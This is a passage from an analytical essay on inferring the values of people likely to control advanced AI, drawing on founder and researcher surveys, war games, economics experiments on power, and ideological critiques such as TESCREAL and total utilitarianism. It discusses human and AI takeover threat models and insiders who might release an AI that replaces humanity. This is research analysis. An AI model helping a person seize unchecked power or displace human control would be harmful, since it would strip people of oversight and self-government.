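The swing could have happened without anyone's values changing. A founder who wanted high taxes and light regulation in 2017 could vote for Democrats as long as the party left technology companies alone. When the Biden administration brought antitrust cases and Trump promised to limit AI regulation, that founder had to choose between the two preferences. Those who switched seem to have cared more about regulation than redistribution. Their choice is more informative than the survey answers, because the survey didn't force founders to give up one policy to get the other.

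Some leaders may only have wanted good relations with whoever was in power. *The 'Tech Left' Stirs, But It's Different This Time* (Lee, 2026) describes signs of renewed opposition in the industry by January 2026, a year after technology executives lined up behind Trump at his inauguration. Forecasts of how a lab head will treat a future government should therefore give party loyalty little weight.

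### AI researchers and lab staff

AI researchers are closer to the technology than most founders are, and some of the people likely to control advanced AI began as researchers. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at leading AI conferences. They overwhelmingly opposed researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but objected much less to other military work, especially logistics. Amodei similarly refused two military uses and accepted the rest, so his position was less unusual among researchers than among the labs that dealt with the Pentagon.

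Researchers agree less about how fast to proceed. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 of them what pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower pace, 38% a faster one and 27% the current one.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts more directly when humanity should build AGI, defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. 23% wanted it as fast as possible, 28% soon, 42% eventually but not soon, and 7% never. Among the 18 respondents who worked in industry, 36% wanted it as fast as possible, but that is only five or six people.

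Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% replied. The worst-case range for any of his percentages is therefore about 90 points wide. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had been in the same fellowship programme, so they may share views that are less common in the rest of the field.

The answers about timing seem to reflect beliefs at least as much as values. Experts who wanted AGI soon tended to agree that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", averaging 3.4 on a five-point scale, while those who never wanted it averaged 1.8. Even if both groups care equally about human survival, this disagreement could be enough to make one group want AGI soon and the other not want it at all.

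One of Field's questions comes closer to measuring final goals. 57% of his experts agreed, and 21% disagreed, that some AIs, now or in the future, may be moral patients, meaning beings whose welfare matters for its own sake. The answers still combine moral views with predictions about AI, because a person might care about any being that can suffer but doubt that a machine ever will. Safety researchers agreed more strongly than academics or people in industry, so labs that recruit heavily from different groups may have staff with different concerns.

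Anthropic has surveyed its own staff, but mostly about what they expect to happen rather than what they want to happen. In *The AI expectations gap*, published in October 2026, it reported that 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The result helps interpret what Anthropic's leaders do, since decisions that look reckless or excessively cautious to the public may make sense to people who expect such rapid progress. But it is almost no evidence of whether they would share power, because someone who expects rapid progress might want to hurry it, slow it down or seize control of it.

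A survey of lab staff's values would need questions that force a choice. For example, researchers could ask whether employees would support a six-month delay for safety if it meant a rival would probably overtake them, or whether an outside body should be able to overrule their chief executive. Comparing their answers with former staff's would also help, because people who strongly disagree with a lab's leaders are more likely to resign and drop out of the sample.

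### What military officers say about AI

Surveys of officials rarely reach the people with authority over AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed local policymakers, who don't command armies or run intelligence agencies. Military officers are closer to the important decisions, but they carry out policy more than they set it.

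Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, surveyed officers studying at two American war colleges, where the services train future senior commanders. He varied whether a person or a machine supervised a hypothetical AI system, and whether the military used it on the battlefield or for strategic decisions. In 2023 he reported that some officers supported using AI systems they didn't trust.

Such an officer may fear that an enemy will use similar systems first, or may believe that an officer's job is to use whatever weapons the government provides. The first is a belief about the enemy and the second is closer to respect for rules, but an outsider who saw only the officer's support for the systems might mistake either for enthusiasm.

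Jai Galliott and colleagues surveyed officer cadets in Australia and found that most would be unwilling to deploy alongside fully autonomous robots. Their reluctance may reflect concern for their own safety more than their views on the ethics of letting machines kill. The cadets are also years away from senior command, and by the time they reach it they may have different information, interests and weapons.

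### A simulated crisis with China

In a war game, officials have to make decisions instead of describing their opinions. For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues ran one with 214 national security experts from the military, government, intelligence agencies and universities. They split the experts into 48 teams, which played senior American officials advising the president in a fictional crisis set in 2026.

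In the war game's scenario, an American aircraft carrier and its escorts are near Taiwan, surrounded by Chinese militia boats that keep manoeuvring dangerously close. The fleet has a new AI defence system that can choose targets and fire by itself. In the first move, each team recommended when the fleet could open fire and how much to leave to the AI. The researchers told some teams that the system identified threats correctly 70–85% of the time, and told others 95–99%. They also varied how well trained the crew was.

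In the second move, the system had fired on the militia boats and killed Chinese fishermen. Some teams learned that China was preparing to take control of the waters around Taiwan, while others learned that it was calling for calm. Each team then recommended a response.

China's behaviour affected what the teams did, but the system's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect. It would be alarming if experts really didn't care whether a weapon that can fire by itself is wrong 3% or 20% of the time. But 48 teams are too few to establish that. With about 24 teams at each level of accuracy, and an option that about half of them choose, the standard error of the difference between the two groups is

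√(0.25/24 + 0.25/24) ≈ 0.14

The researchers couldn't rule out chance for differences smaller than about 28 percentage points, so the teams may have cared a good deal about accuracy without the experiment detecting it.

Teams that acted aggressively in the first move had a 94% probability of doing so again in the second, compared with 65% for teams that had shown restraint. An aggressive second move is thus weak evidence of how a team began, with a likelihood ratio of 94/65 ≈ 1.4. Restraint in the second move is about six times as probable from a team that had also shown restraint in the first (35% against 6%). This ratio is very uncertain, because so few teams switched from aggression to restraint, but it makes sense that restraint is more informative when events push almost everyone towards force.

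The label "aggressive" is also very broad. In the second move, it covers gathering foreign intelligence, deterring an attack and launching one, while only diplomacy and economic incentives count as de-escalation. A team that defended the fleet and collected intelligence while trying to calm the crisis would still have taken several "aggressive" actions. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that the classification is subjective.

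### What a game can show about values

This game is limited as evidence of values mainly because the president had already set the players' priorities. They were to protect American service members first, then limit damage to the fleet, then avoid escalating the crisis. A player who cared more about avoiding war than saving the ships would have had to disobey to act on that preference. The results show how experts pursue goals that someone else has ranked, which helps predict what advisers would do under a given president. They are much weaker evidence of what the same people would choose if they set the priorities themselves, as a president or defence secretary does.

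Players also know that nobody will die. Some may take risks to see what happens, and others may act tough in front of colleagues. The teams decided together, so a team's choice can't be attributed to any one member.

Still, people seem to bring some of their real scruples into games. Lamparth and colleagues cite a history of early American war games in which computer models that replaced human players behaved more "rationally" but used nuclear weapons more. One explanation is that the human players were reluctant to kill, and nobody had programmed that reluctance into the models. If so, the players showed something they valued, even though the deaths were imaginary.

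To simulate a particular leader, a language model would need an accurate description of the leader's values, which is what the observer is trying to find out. The description may also have little effect. When Lamparth and colleagues had three OpenAI models simulate teams in the same game, describing every player as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the simulated choices. Newer models may follow such descriptions better.

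A game designed to reveal values would let players set their own priorities and require them to give up some power in exchange for safety or outside control. The role-playing game Intelligence Rising comes closer, because its players run AI companies and governments competing to develop advanced AI. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues reviewed 43 sessions in 2024 and reported that players often fell into races and found it difficult to cooperate. These findings are impressions from the people who ran the game, not measurements, and a player who races may be responding to the rules or to the other players. To separate these causes from a desire for power, organisers could give some players a secure lead and see whether they still refused outside limits. Even then, a lab head who took part would know that others were watching and would lose nothing real by giving up an imaginary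 company.

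## Experiments on wealth and power

Economists and psychologists can have people make choices with real money, or randomly assign some of them power over others. The stakes are real, unlike those in war games, but the sums are small and the power rarely lasts longer than an afternoon. Even so, these experiments address the hardest problem in estimating the values of the likely controllers, which is that boards, courts, rivals or voters still constrain all of them, and they might behave very differently without those constraints.

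### How elites divide money

Raymond Fisman, Pamela Jakiela, Shachar Kariv and Daniel Markovits asked 208 students at Yale Law School to divide real money between themselves and an anonymous stranger. They compared the students with 309 Americans aged 40 or under who broadly represented the public, according to The Practice's *Economic Inequality* (2015). The amount the stranger received for each dollar given up changed from round to round, and could be as little as ten cents or as much as ten dollars, Fisman and Markovits explained in Slate (2015).

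Changing how much the recipient gets for each dollar given up shows whether people care more about equality or about the total. Suppose a student has $10, and each dollar given up is worth only ten cents to a stranger. A student who cared about equality would give up $9.09, leaving each of them with 91 cents. A student who cared about the total would keep the money in that round but give a lot away when each dollar turned into ten, while a selfish student would keep everything in both rounds.

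Almost 80% of the law students favoured the larger total over equality, compared with just under 50% of the public, although Democrats outnumbered Republicans among the students by more than ten to one. Berkeley undergraduates fell in between. Markovits called the pattern "an eliteness effect" in the Yale Daily News article *Are the elite fundamentally different from other Americans*. The students' choices also predicted their jobs. Those who favoured the total were more likely to work in the private sector, and those who favoured equality were more likely to join nonprofits.

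Fisman and colleagues also reported that the Yale and Berkeley students were twice as likely as other Americans to be selfish, but this finding is much less reliable. In *Are elites really less fair-minded?*, Nax and colleagues pointed out that the elite students had played an interactive version of the game, while the public had played a standard one. When Nax and colleagues gave everyone the standard version, they found no significant class differences, and any hint of one suggested that higher-class people were less selfish.

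The preference for a larger total has better support, because Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2025), in *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?*, found it with a different design. They asked 271 business students at Cornell to divide money between two strangers, so the students had nothing to gain. The strangers had competed at a short encryption task for $6. When a coin flip decided the winner, the students left the winner with about $4.30 on average, compared with about $3.90 in comparable samples of the American public. When each dollar taken from the winner gave the loser only fifty cents, the students redistributed much less, whereas the public in earlier studies had hardly reacted to such losses.

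A lab head with these preferences might accept a future in which a few people own almost everything, as long as it made the world richer overall. That fits what technology founders said in 2017 about putting growth ahead of equality. But neither experiment tested whether the students would let anyone else choose the split.

Paul Smeets, Rob Bauer and Uri Gneezy (2015) recruited several hundred customers of a Dutch bank who each had at least €1 million, and gave each of them €100 to divide between themselves and someone on a low income. The millionaires gave away about €70 on average, more than participants in any previous study of this kind, who had typically given a little over a quarter of the money. They were less generous in a version where the other person could reject the offer and leave both with nothing, perhaps because it felt like bargaining rather than charity.

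The millionaires gave most when they had complete power over the money, which is encouraging, but €70 is at most 0.007% of a millionaire's wealth. Someone who controlled an immensely productive AI economy might be able to keep everyone else comfortable for a similarly tiny share of their wealth. The Dutch result is therefore mildly reassuring about whether such a person would provide for others' basic needs, but it is no evidence about whether they would give them a vote.

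### Does wealth make people less ethical?

*Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior* (Piff et al., 2012) reported seven studies in which people of higher social class behaved less ethically. They broke the law more often while driving, took more sweets that were meant for children, and cheated more to win a prize. In a negotiation study, 108 participants played an employer who knew that a job would soon disappear and had to decide what to tell an applicant who wanted to stay in it long term. Higher-class participants were more willing to lie. The paper attributed the pattern partly to higher-class people's more favourable view of greed.

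The negotiation study's sample of 108 is far too small to settle the matter. Batruch, Sommet and Autin repeated the study as part of a project with 33,536 participants, reported in *Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries* (2025). People of higher class were slightly less willing to deceive the applicant in the United States, France and India, and there was no clear difference in Switzerland. In the same three countries, however, higher class was correlated with more narcissism and a stronger sense of entitlement, at about 0.25 in the United States. Apparently people can feel they deserve more than others without being more willing to lie to get it.

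These answers were hypothetical, but Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021) tested real conduct in *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior*. They deliberately misdelivered letters to 180 rich and 180 poor households in a Dutch city. Each envelope visibly held a postcard from a grandfather to his grandson and either a banknote or a transfer card that only the grandson could use. Rich households forwarded 81% of the letters and poor households 38%. Nobody knew that researchers were watching, so the rich weren't protecting their image. Money worries explain part of the gap, since poor households forwarded fewer letters the longer it had been since payday. After allowing for that, and counting only the envelopes without cash, rich households were still 31 percentage points more likely to forward them.

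The difference looks much smaller when many studies are combined. *People from Higher Social Classes are Slightly More Prosocial* (Wu, 2025) describes an analysis of 471 studies covering 2.34 million people. Higher-class people helped others slightly more, but only when others could see them. PsyPost gives the correlations as 0.065 in public and 0.016 in private. Even at the larger figure, class accounts for only about 0.4% of the variation between people (0.065²). Only a few of the studies compared public with private conduct, and billionaires are too rare to affect any of these results. Still, an observer can infer almost nothing about a lab head's honesty or kindness from wealth alone.

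### Giving people power at random

Powerful people may have differed from everyone else before they gained power, so comparing the two groups can't show what power does to people. Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) avoided this problem by assigning some participants to be leaders, who decided what to pay themselves and their followers. Leaders could choose payments that increased their own earnings but reduced the group's total. In an experiment with 478 people, leaders chose such payments more often if they had more followers, and also if they had more options.

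A second experiment, with 240 people, followed leaders over repeated decisions. People who had scored as more honest beforehand started out taking less, but power still made them more selfish. The effect was strongest in leaders who had both a lot of power and high testosterone.

Katherine DeCelles and colleagues (2012), by contrast, found that the effect of feeling powerful depended on a person's *moral identity*, which is how important being honest, kind and fair is to their sense of self. They measured this in about a hundred students, who then wrote about either an ordinary day or a time when they had felt powerful. Afterwards each student could take up to ten points from a shared pool to improve their chance of winning $100, knowing that the pool would run out if everyone took too much. After writing about an ordinary day, students took about 6.5 points whatever their moral identity.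 After writing about power, those with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and those with a strong one about 5.5.

An observer who saw the students only on ordinary days couldn't have told which of them would take more when they felt powerful. The questionnaire predicted this better, but a lab head who knew its purpose could easily fake the answers. Remembering power is also much weaker than having it, and many findings from short writing tasks like this one have failed to replicate.

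### Does power corrupt or reveal?

"Power corrupts" and "power reveals" make different predictions. Suppose we score everyone's conduct so that zero is the average among people under ordinary limits and higher is better. Then

conduct with power = a + b × conduct without power

If power corrupts everybody equally, a is negative and b is 1. If power only reveals differences that ordinary limits had hidden, a is zero and b is greater than 1. A lab head who scores 0.5 today would fall to −0.5 with great power if a = −1 and b = 1, but would rise to 1 if a = 0 and b = 2.

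If power corrupts, observers should therefore discount everyone's good record and expect leaders to get worse the longer they rule. They should instead expect small differences between leaders to become large, with no steady decline, if power reveals character. The decline among honest leaders in Bendahan's experiment fits the first view, while DeCelles's students moved in opposite directions, which fits the second. The review *On power and its corrupting effects* describes brain-imaging experiments that seem to fit both. Power made people in general less averse to receiving more than others, and weakened self-restraint particularly in those already inclined to put themselves first.

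Power could both make people worse on average and widen the gaps between them. But experiments with a few dollars of prize money can't establish how large either effect would be in someone who controlled an army or an economy.

### What rulers do without checks

Studies of people in office involve much larger stakes. In 2011 Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan used government audits to compare Brazilian mayors who could stand for re-election with mayors who couldn't. Those who could stand again misappropriated 27% less money. This difference appeared even though courts, auditors and the press constrained both groups, and it suggests that some mayors behave well only while voters can punish them.

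King Leopold II was a constitutional monarch in Belgium, where parliament extended the right to vote and restricted child labour during his reign. From 1885 to 1908 he also ruled the Congo as his private possession. His agents there used forced labour, hostages and mutilation to collect rubber, and probably millions of people died. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita treats this contrast as a natural experiment on how institutions affect a ruler's conduct. The experiment isn't clean, because Leopold may simply have cared less about Africans than about Belgians, though nobody could have learned that from how he governed Belgium.

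To separate the effect of individual leaders from that of their countries, Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2005) studied 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accident, because the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. They found that economic growth often changed, for better or worse, after an autocrat died, but not after a democratic leader did. This supports the idea that removing checks widens the differences between leaders, though those differences may reflect judgement as much as goals.

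Unchecked rulers also seem more dangerous on average. Jessica Weeks found in 2012 that dictators with great personal power started more international conflicts than civilian autocrats whom a party elite could remove. The constrained autocrats started conflicts about as rarely as democracies did.

None of these rulers had completely unchecked power, because even a dictator needs people to collect taxes and carry guns. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that obedient AI could do this work instead, so a ruler would no longer depend on anyone's cooperation. If so, controlling advanced AI may change a person's behavior more than power changed these rulers. But we may also overestimate the change by looking at dictators, because many of them fought or schemed for their position, and people willing to do that were already unusual.

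### People who seize power are not a random sample

Davidson builds on this last point in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025). Most people wouldn't try to use AI to take over the world, and those who would are more likely to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, psychopathy and a readiness to manipulate others). Davidson leans towards thinking that a takeover by such a person would be worse than one by an AI, though he calls the essay a rough note.

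To see how strong the selection could be, suppose that moral character follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If only people below −1.5 would seize power, they make up about 6.7% of humanity, and their average is

−φ(1.5) / Φ(−1.5) = −0.130 / 0.067 ≈ −1.9

where φ is the height of the bell curve at that point and Φ is the share of people below it. The average person who would seize power is therefore worse than about 97% of people. We could conclude this without knowing anything else about them.

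Davidson himself says that a single scale of good and bad isn't quite right, because whether someone seizes power depends mainly on how much they respect cooperation, law and other people's freedom, and only partly on their long-term goals. Someone who judges acts purely by their results has a reason to seize power whatever their goals are. In terms of the four senses of "values", the selection acts more on respect for rules and consent than on final goals.

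This makes a large difference to the estimate. Let the −1.9 describe respect for rules, and suppose that this respect has a correlation of 0.3 with how good a person's final goals are. If both follow bell curves, the average final goals of people who would seize power are

0.3 × (−1.9) ≈ −0.6

which is still worse than about 72% of people, but far from monstrous. Nobody has measured this correlation, and it is the number that matters most here.

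### Winning is not the same as seizing

A lab head could also gain control of advanced AI by building the best product, and an official could gain it by winning an election. Bad character may help in either contest, but neither requires breaking a law or betraying anyone, so people well above −1.5 can win too. Markets select for skill, ambition, access to money and luck, while elections select for some of the same things and for likability.

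The best available evidence suggests that it helps only a little. In 2019 Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé combined studies of psychopathic tendencies at work and found a correlation of only about 0.07 with becoming a leader. The one person in a thousand most likely to become a leader is on average 3.4 standard deviations above the mean in whatever makes people leaders. If the same correlation holds that far up, such people are

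0.07 × 3.4 ≈ 0.24

standard deviations more psychopathic than average, compared with the 1.9 in the example of seizing power. The studies mostly covered ordinary workplaces, and a race to build advanced AI may reward ruthlessness more. With a correlation of 0.3, the figure would be about 1. Even then, winning the race would be much weaker evidence of bad character than staging a coup.

The selection can also happen in two stages. Hugo Chávez in Venezuela and Viktor Orbán in Hungary both won elections, then used their office to weaken the checks on their power. Their victories were little evidence that they would do this, but each step they took against the courts, the press or the electoral system was a good reason to revise the estimate of their values. Similarly, a lab head who succeeds in the market and leaves the checks in the company's charter alone gives observers little reason for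 alarm. If the same person secretly made AI systems loyal only to him or her, Davidson's selection argument would apply almost in full.

### Replies to Davidson

Several commenters on the forum version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* objected that Davidson was too optimistic about AI. They argued that today's models may be kind only because companies train and instruct them to be, and that an AI takeover would be more likely than a human one to cause human extinction. These objections affect his comparison, but they don't make a human who seizes power any better.

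One commenter argued, more relevantly, that most human desires beyond physical ones are about other people. A ruler may want to be loved, admired or feared, which requires other humans to exist. Someone replied that this is not very reassuring, since a ruler with absolute power could satisfy such desires by making everyone submit, or might come to prefer the company of AI. Historical conquerors treated some people well partly because they needed them, so their kindness to allies is poor evidence of how they would have treated them otherwise.

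By that reasoning, how a lab head treats investors, star researchers and regulators shows little about how they would treat people they didn't need. Their conduct towards former staff with no shares left to sell, or critics with no audience, is better evidence, although even then cruelty could lead to a lawsuit or a damaging news story.

Davidson also raises the more hopeful possibility that people who behave badly to get ahead may have less reason to once they have secure power and enormous wealth. This seems plausible for someone who lies to win contracts, but much less so for someone who enjoys hurting people or wants revenge, because power would give them more opportunities.

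David Althaus and Tobias Baumann studied this second kind of person in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020). They add sadism to the three dark traits and argue that leaders such as Hitler, Stalin and Mao showed many of these traits to an extreme degree. They worry most about malevolent people with self-control, because impulsive ones tend to ruin their own careers. A patient malevolent person will behave well for as long as it benefits them. Years of decent conduct under today's limits are therefore weaker evidence against malevolence than they seem, particularly if the person always had something to lose by behaving badly.

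Althaus and Baumann recommend developing measures of malevolence that are hard to fake, and making it harder for malevolent people to gain power. They also note that many dictators rose during political upheaval, when the usual filters fail. But because extreme malevolence is rare, even a good test would often be wrong about the people it flags. If 2% of candidates for a powerful position were malevolent, and a test caught 80% of them but also flagged 10% of the others, it would flag 16 malevolent people and 98 others in every 1,000 candidates. A flagged candidate would have only a 14% chance of being malevolent. Diagnoses that journalists or rivals make from interviews and posts are probably less accurate than such a test.

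## Inferences from group labels and ideology

Observers can rarely give a lab head a personality test, so they guess the person's values from group labels such as "billionaire", "general", "effective altruist" or "member of the Chinese Communist Party". These labels are legitimate evidence because they give an estimate a base rate to start from. But people are bad at judging base rates, and they tend to err in the same direction.

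### How stereotypes exaggerate

Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016) argue in *Stereotypes* that when people are asked what a group is like, they answer the easier question of what sets it apart. Only about 10% of the Irish have red hair, but it comes to mind first because it is much rarer elsewhere. People picture Florida as full of elderly residents, although they make up only about 17% of its population.

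In their model, people have the true figures in memory but give extra weight to whatever is over-represented in the group. One version of the formula is

weight of a type = share in group × (share in group / share in comparison group)^θ

where θ measures how strongly the contrast distorts the person's beliefs. If θ is 0, there is no distortion. Dividing each weight by the total gives the share that the person perceives.

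Suppose that 10% of staff at AI labs think AI should eventually replace humanity, compared with 1% of the public. With θ = 1:

believers: 0.10 × (0.10 / 0.01) = 1.00  
everyone else: 0.90 × (0.90 / 0.99) ≈ 0.82  
perceived share of believers = 1.00 / 1.82 ≈ 55%

The observer now thinks most of the staff hold a view that nine in ten of them reject. If the observer had compared the staff with a group of philosophers, 8% of whom held the view, the estimate would have been only about 12%. Bordalo and colleagues found the same dependence on context in the laboratory, where people changed their estimates of what was in one set of everyday objects when the researchers changed the set beside it.

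Stereotypes of this kind contain some truth, since the believers in the example are more common at the labs. They mislead most when two groups are largely alike and differ mainly in something rare, which is probably how AI executives differ from other executives. They are also hard to correct. In an earlier version of the paper, Bordalo and colleagues showed that people who think this way overreact to news that fits the stereotype and ignore news that contradicts it.

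### How people picture political parties

In *The Parties in our Heads*, Ahler and Sood (2017) measured how large such errors can be. They asked 1,000 Americans in March 2015 what share of each party's supporters belonged to groups commonly associated with that party.

| Group | Average guess | True share |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans who earn over $250,000 | 38% | 2% |
| Democrats who are gay, lesbian or bisexual | 32% | 6% |
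| Democrats who are atheist or agnostic | 29% | 9% |
| Democrats who belong to a union | 39% | 11% |
| Republicans aged 65 or over | 39% | 21% |
| Democrats who are black | 42% | 24% |
| Republicans who are evangelical | 42% | 34% |
| Republicans who live in the South | 40% | 36% |

People made larger errors about the opposing party than about their own. For seven of the eight groups, those who followed politics most closely made the largest errors. Paying people for accurate answers didn't reduce the errors, so they weren't just expressing dislike. Someone who reads about AI companies every day may therefore have a worse idea of what their staff typically believe than someone who doesn't, because the news focuses on unusual people.

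Stereotypes may not be the main cause of these errors, because people overestimate small proportions of almost anything. YouGov found the same pattern in 2025 when it asked 3,906 Americans to estimate the size of groups in the whole population. In *Muslims, Gays, and Vowels*, Weisberg describes a 2017 study by David Landy and colleagues that found no bias about particular groups beyond this general one. Guay, Marghetis and colleagues also favour a general explanation in *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups* (2025).

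The sizes of the errors partly support the view that people generally overestimate small shares. Even if Republicans were twice as likely as others to earn over $250,000, the stereotype formula with θ = 1 would raise the estimate from the true 2% to only about 4%, far below the 38% people guessed. But a general tendency to overestimate small shares can't explain why people in one of Ahler and Sood's experiments guessed that 12% of Republicans were not Christian, when the true figure was 19%. Both mechanisms probably contribute, and either would lead an observer to think that a rare and alarming belief is common in AI labs.

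Accurate figures on who belongs to a group help somewhat. When Ahler and Sood told participants the real make-up of the opposing party, the participants saw its supporters as less extreme.

### Company, belief and conduct

An argument from ideology usually needs to establish that a person moved in a certain circle, holds its doctrine, and would act on that doctrine if they had the power. Writers often prove only the first and let readers assume the rest.

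People join a group for friends, jobs, money or love as well as for ideas. Those who accept its doctrine may still reject the stranger conclusions, or accept them in theory and never act on them. Each of the best-known ideological accounts of AI's leaders is weak on at least one of these points.

### The Californian ideology

In a 1995 essay, the British media theorists Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron described a "Californian ideology" that joined the counterculture of the 1960s to free-market economics. They argued that its adherents expected computers to free individuals from both the state and big business, and forgot how much public money had built the industry.

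Marc Andreessen fits this description fairly well. His 2023 manifesto presents technology and markets as the solution to nearly every problem, and he funds opposition to AI rules. Other leaders fit it much less. Altman has argued both for and against government approval of new models, and Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous ones. Hassabis built his company in London. Anyone who expected all four to resist government oversight would have been wrong about at least two at some point.

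The essay described a culture, and even an accurate description of a culture can be a poor guide to its members. Malhotra distinguishes between studying Silicon Valley's politics by reading its leading thinkers and by placing its business leaders in existing political categories. The first approach turns up many unusual worldviews, which may or may not affect what anyone does in politics. The 2017 founders' survey took the second approach and found that most founders weren't libertarians.

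### The TESCREAL thesis

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL in 2023 for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Adherents of the first four look forward to humans overcoming their biological limits, machines becoming far more intelligent than people, or life spreading through space. Rationalists try to reason without bias, effective altruists try to do the most good with their time and money, and longtermists give great weight to people who will live in the distant future.

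*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's institute, DAIR, summarises the central claim that the values behind much of the effort to build AGI are rooted in Anglo-American eugenics. Jaiswal (2025), also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, adds that Gebru and Torres object to AGI itself, because engineers can't make a system safe if nobody has defined what it is for. Gebru and Torres draw their evidence from leaders' writings, links between organisations, and the history of the movements.

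Critics dispute whether these seven movements belong together. Ozy Brennan, writing in Asterisk, a magazine close to effective altruism, says that Gebru and Torres treat different philosophies as one and take thought experiments out of context. Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, joked that he had never met a cosmist. Eli Sennesh and James Hughes call the grouping a left-wing conspiracy theory and point out that some of the movements contradict each other.

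Habryka's joke is a weaker objection than it seems, because Gebru and Torres claim only that the movements overlap, not that every member shares all their beliefs. The movements do overlap. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the most influential writers on the danger of AI, both called themselves transhumanists, and Hassabis met Peter Thiel, an early investor in DeepMind, through a conference on the singularity. The thesis may be largely right as a history of how AGI became a respectable goal.

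The TESCREAL label works much less well for predicting what a particular leader will do. According to Truthdig, Andreessen's Twitter profile for a time described him as a "TESCREAList", though he may have meant it as a taunt. His manifesto then listed "existential risk" among the enemies of progress, while many longtermists work mainly to reduce that risk. Yudkowsky wants governments to halt the development of more powerful AI, while Andreessen wants it to go faster. If the label fits both men about equally well, it gives almost no evidence about whether a leader would delay a dangerous release (a likelihood ratio near 1).

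Individual statements are also hard to interpret. In August 2022, Musk wrote that a longtermist book by the philosopher William MacAskill was "a close match for my philosophy". That is some evidence that he accepts the book's general outlook, but praising a book commits him to nothing, and the book also argues against letting any one group settle humanity's future. Altman appears in many accounts of TESCREAL, yet in 2023 he criticised effective altruism as badly flawed.

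Transhumanism's link with eugenics doesn't help predict a lab head's values either. Some founders of transhumanism supported eugenics, but people can adopt an idea without adopting its inventors' reasons. A lab head who thought that more intelligent beings deserve more power would be a serious concern, but whether someone holds that belief is best judged from their own words and choices.

### The charge against utilitarians

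AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (September 2026) argues more specifically that many people in AI companies are total utilitarians. Total utilitarians think the right act is the one that produces the most total wellbeing, no matter who or what experiences it. If AIs can be happy, and can turn electricity into happiness more efficiently than people can, total utilitarianism seems to recommend giving AIs nearly everything.

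The essay argues that utilitarians who couldn't have both human survival and a vast number of happy AIs would probably choose the AIs. It also cites a paper by Carl Shulman and Bostrom, which discusses a compromise that would give such AIs 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%.

This is a fair argument about what the theory implies, though utilitarians can doubt that AIs will be conscious, or hold that people who believe they have calculated the best future are so often mistaken that they should keep to ordinary rules. The argument about particular people is much weaker. According to the essay, Amodei shared a house in 2016 with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of leading effective altruist organisations who now works at Anthropic. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, and Amanda Askell, who leads work on the character of Anthropic's models, was once married to MacAskill. These relationships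 reveal very little about what any of these people believe, and AI Frontiers concedes that perhaps none of them would endorse human extinction.

There is better evidence for at least one of them, Karnofsky. In 2022, before he joined Anthropic, he published an essay warning other effective altruists that maximising any single thing is dangerous, and that the movement was safest when its members didn't take maximising too seriously. He was criticising his own side, so the essay is more informative than a denial to a hostile journalist. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term effective altruism. Her statement is weaker evidence of what she thinks, because by then the movement had become an embarrassment to many companies.

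Larry Page, whose shares give him a large vote at Google's parent company, reportedly called digital life "the natural and desirable next step". This is the clearest statement in favour of replacing humans that the AI Frontiers essay attributes to one of the likely controllers, but the essay doesn't class Page as a utilitarian. It counts him among the accelerationists, who value intelligence and growth more than wellbeing, and whom it considers less of a threat than utilitarians. The quoted wording comes from the physicist Max Tegmark's summary of an argument between Page and Musk at a party. It is decent evidence that Page found the idea attractive in 2015, but poor evidence of how he would vote on it today.

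### From doctrine to conduct

Some people do act on such doctrines. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was a prominent effective altruist. In a 2022 interview he said he would accept a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the world and a 49% chance of destroying it, and would keep betting. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023. Caroline Ellison, who ran his trading firm, testified that he didn't think rules against lying and stealing fitted his utilitarian outlook. She was cooperating with prosecutors in the hope of a lighter sentence, and greed would explain much of what he did equally well. But her testimony is consistent with his public statements.

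He is one of thousands of people with similar views, so his case shows that acting on the doctrine is possible, not that it is common. To estimate how common, an observer has to multiply. Suppose that 40% of lab staff with ties to effective altruism are total utilitarians, that a quarter of those accept that happy AIs should replace people, and that a fifth of those would act on this even after the public had voted to keep humans in charge:

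0.40 × 0.25 × 0.20 = 2%

The figures are invented, but the result stays small unless all three are high. Other people may also hand control to AI, for example because competitors are doing it, so this 2% is best compared with the risk from colleagues without such ties.

Published estimates are rough. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher cited by AI Frontiers, thinks about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior, and another 5% because AI would be fitter to survive. These figures are his impressions of the profession, and someone who is comfortable with extinction may not be willing to bring it about.

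A small probability can still matter a great deal when many people have access. If 20 employees each had an independent 2% chance of releasing such an AI, and any of them could do it alone, the chance that at least one would is

1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33%

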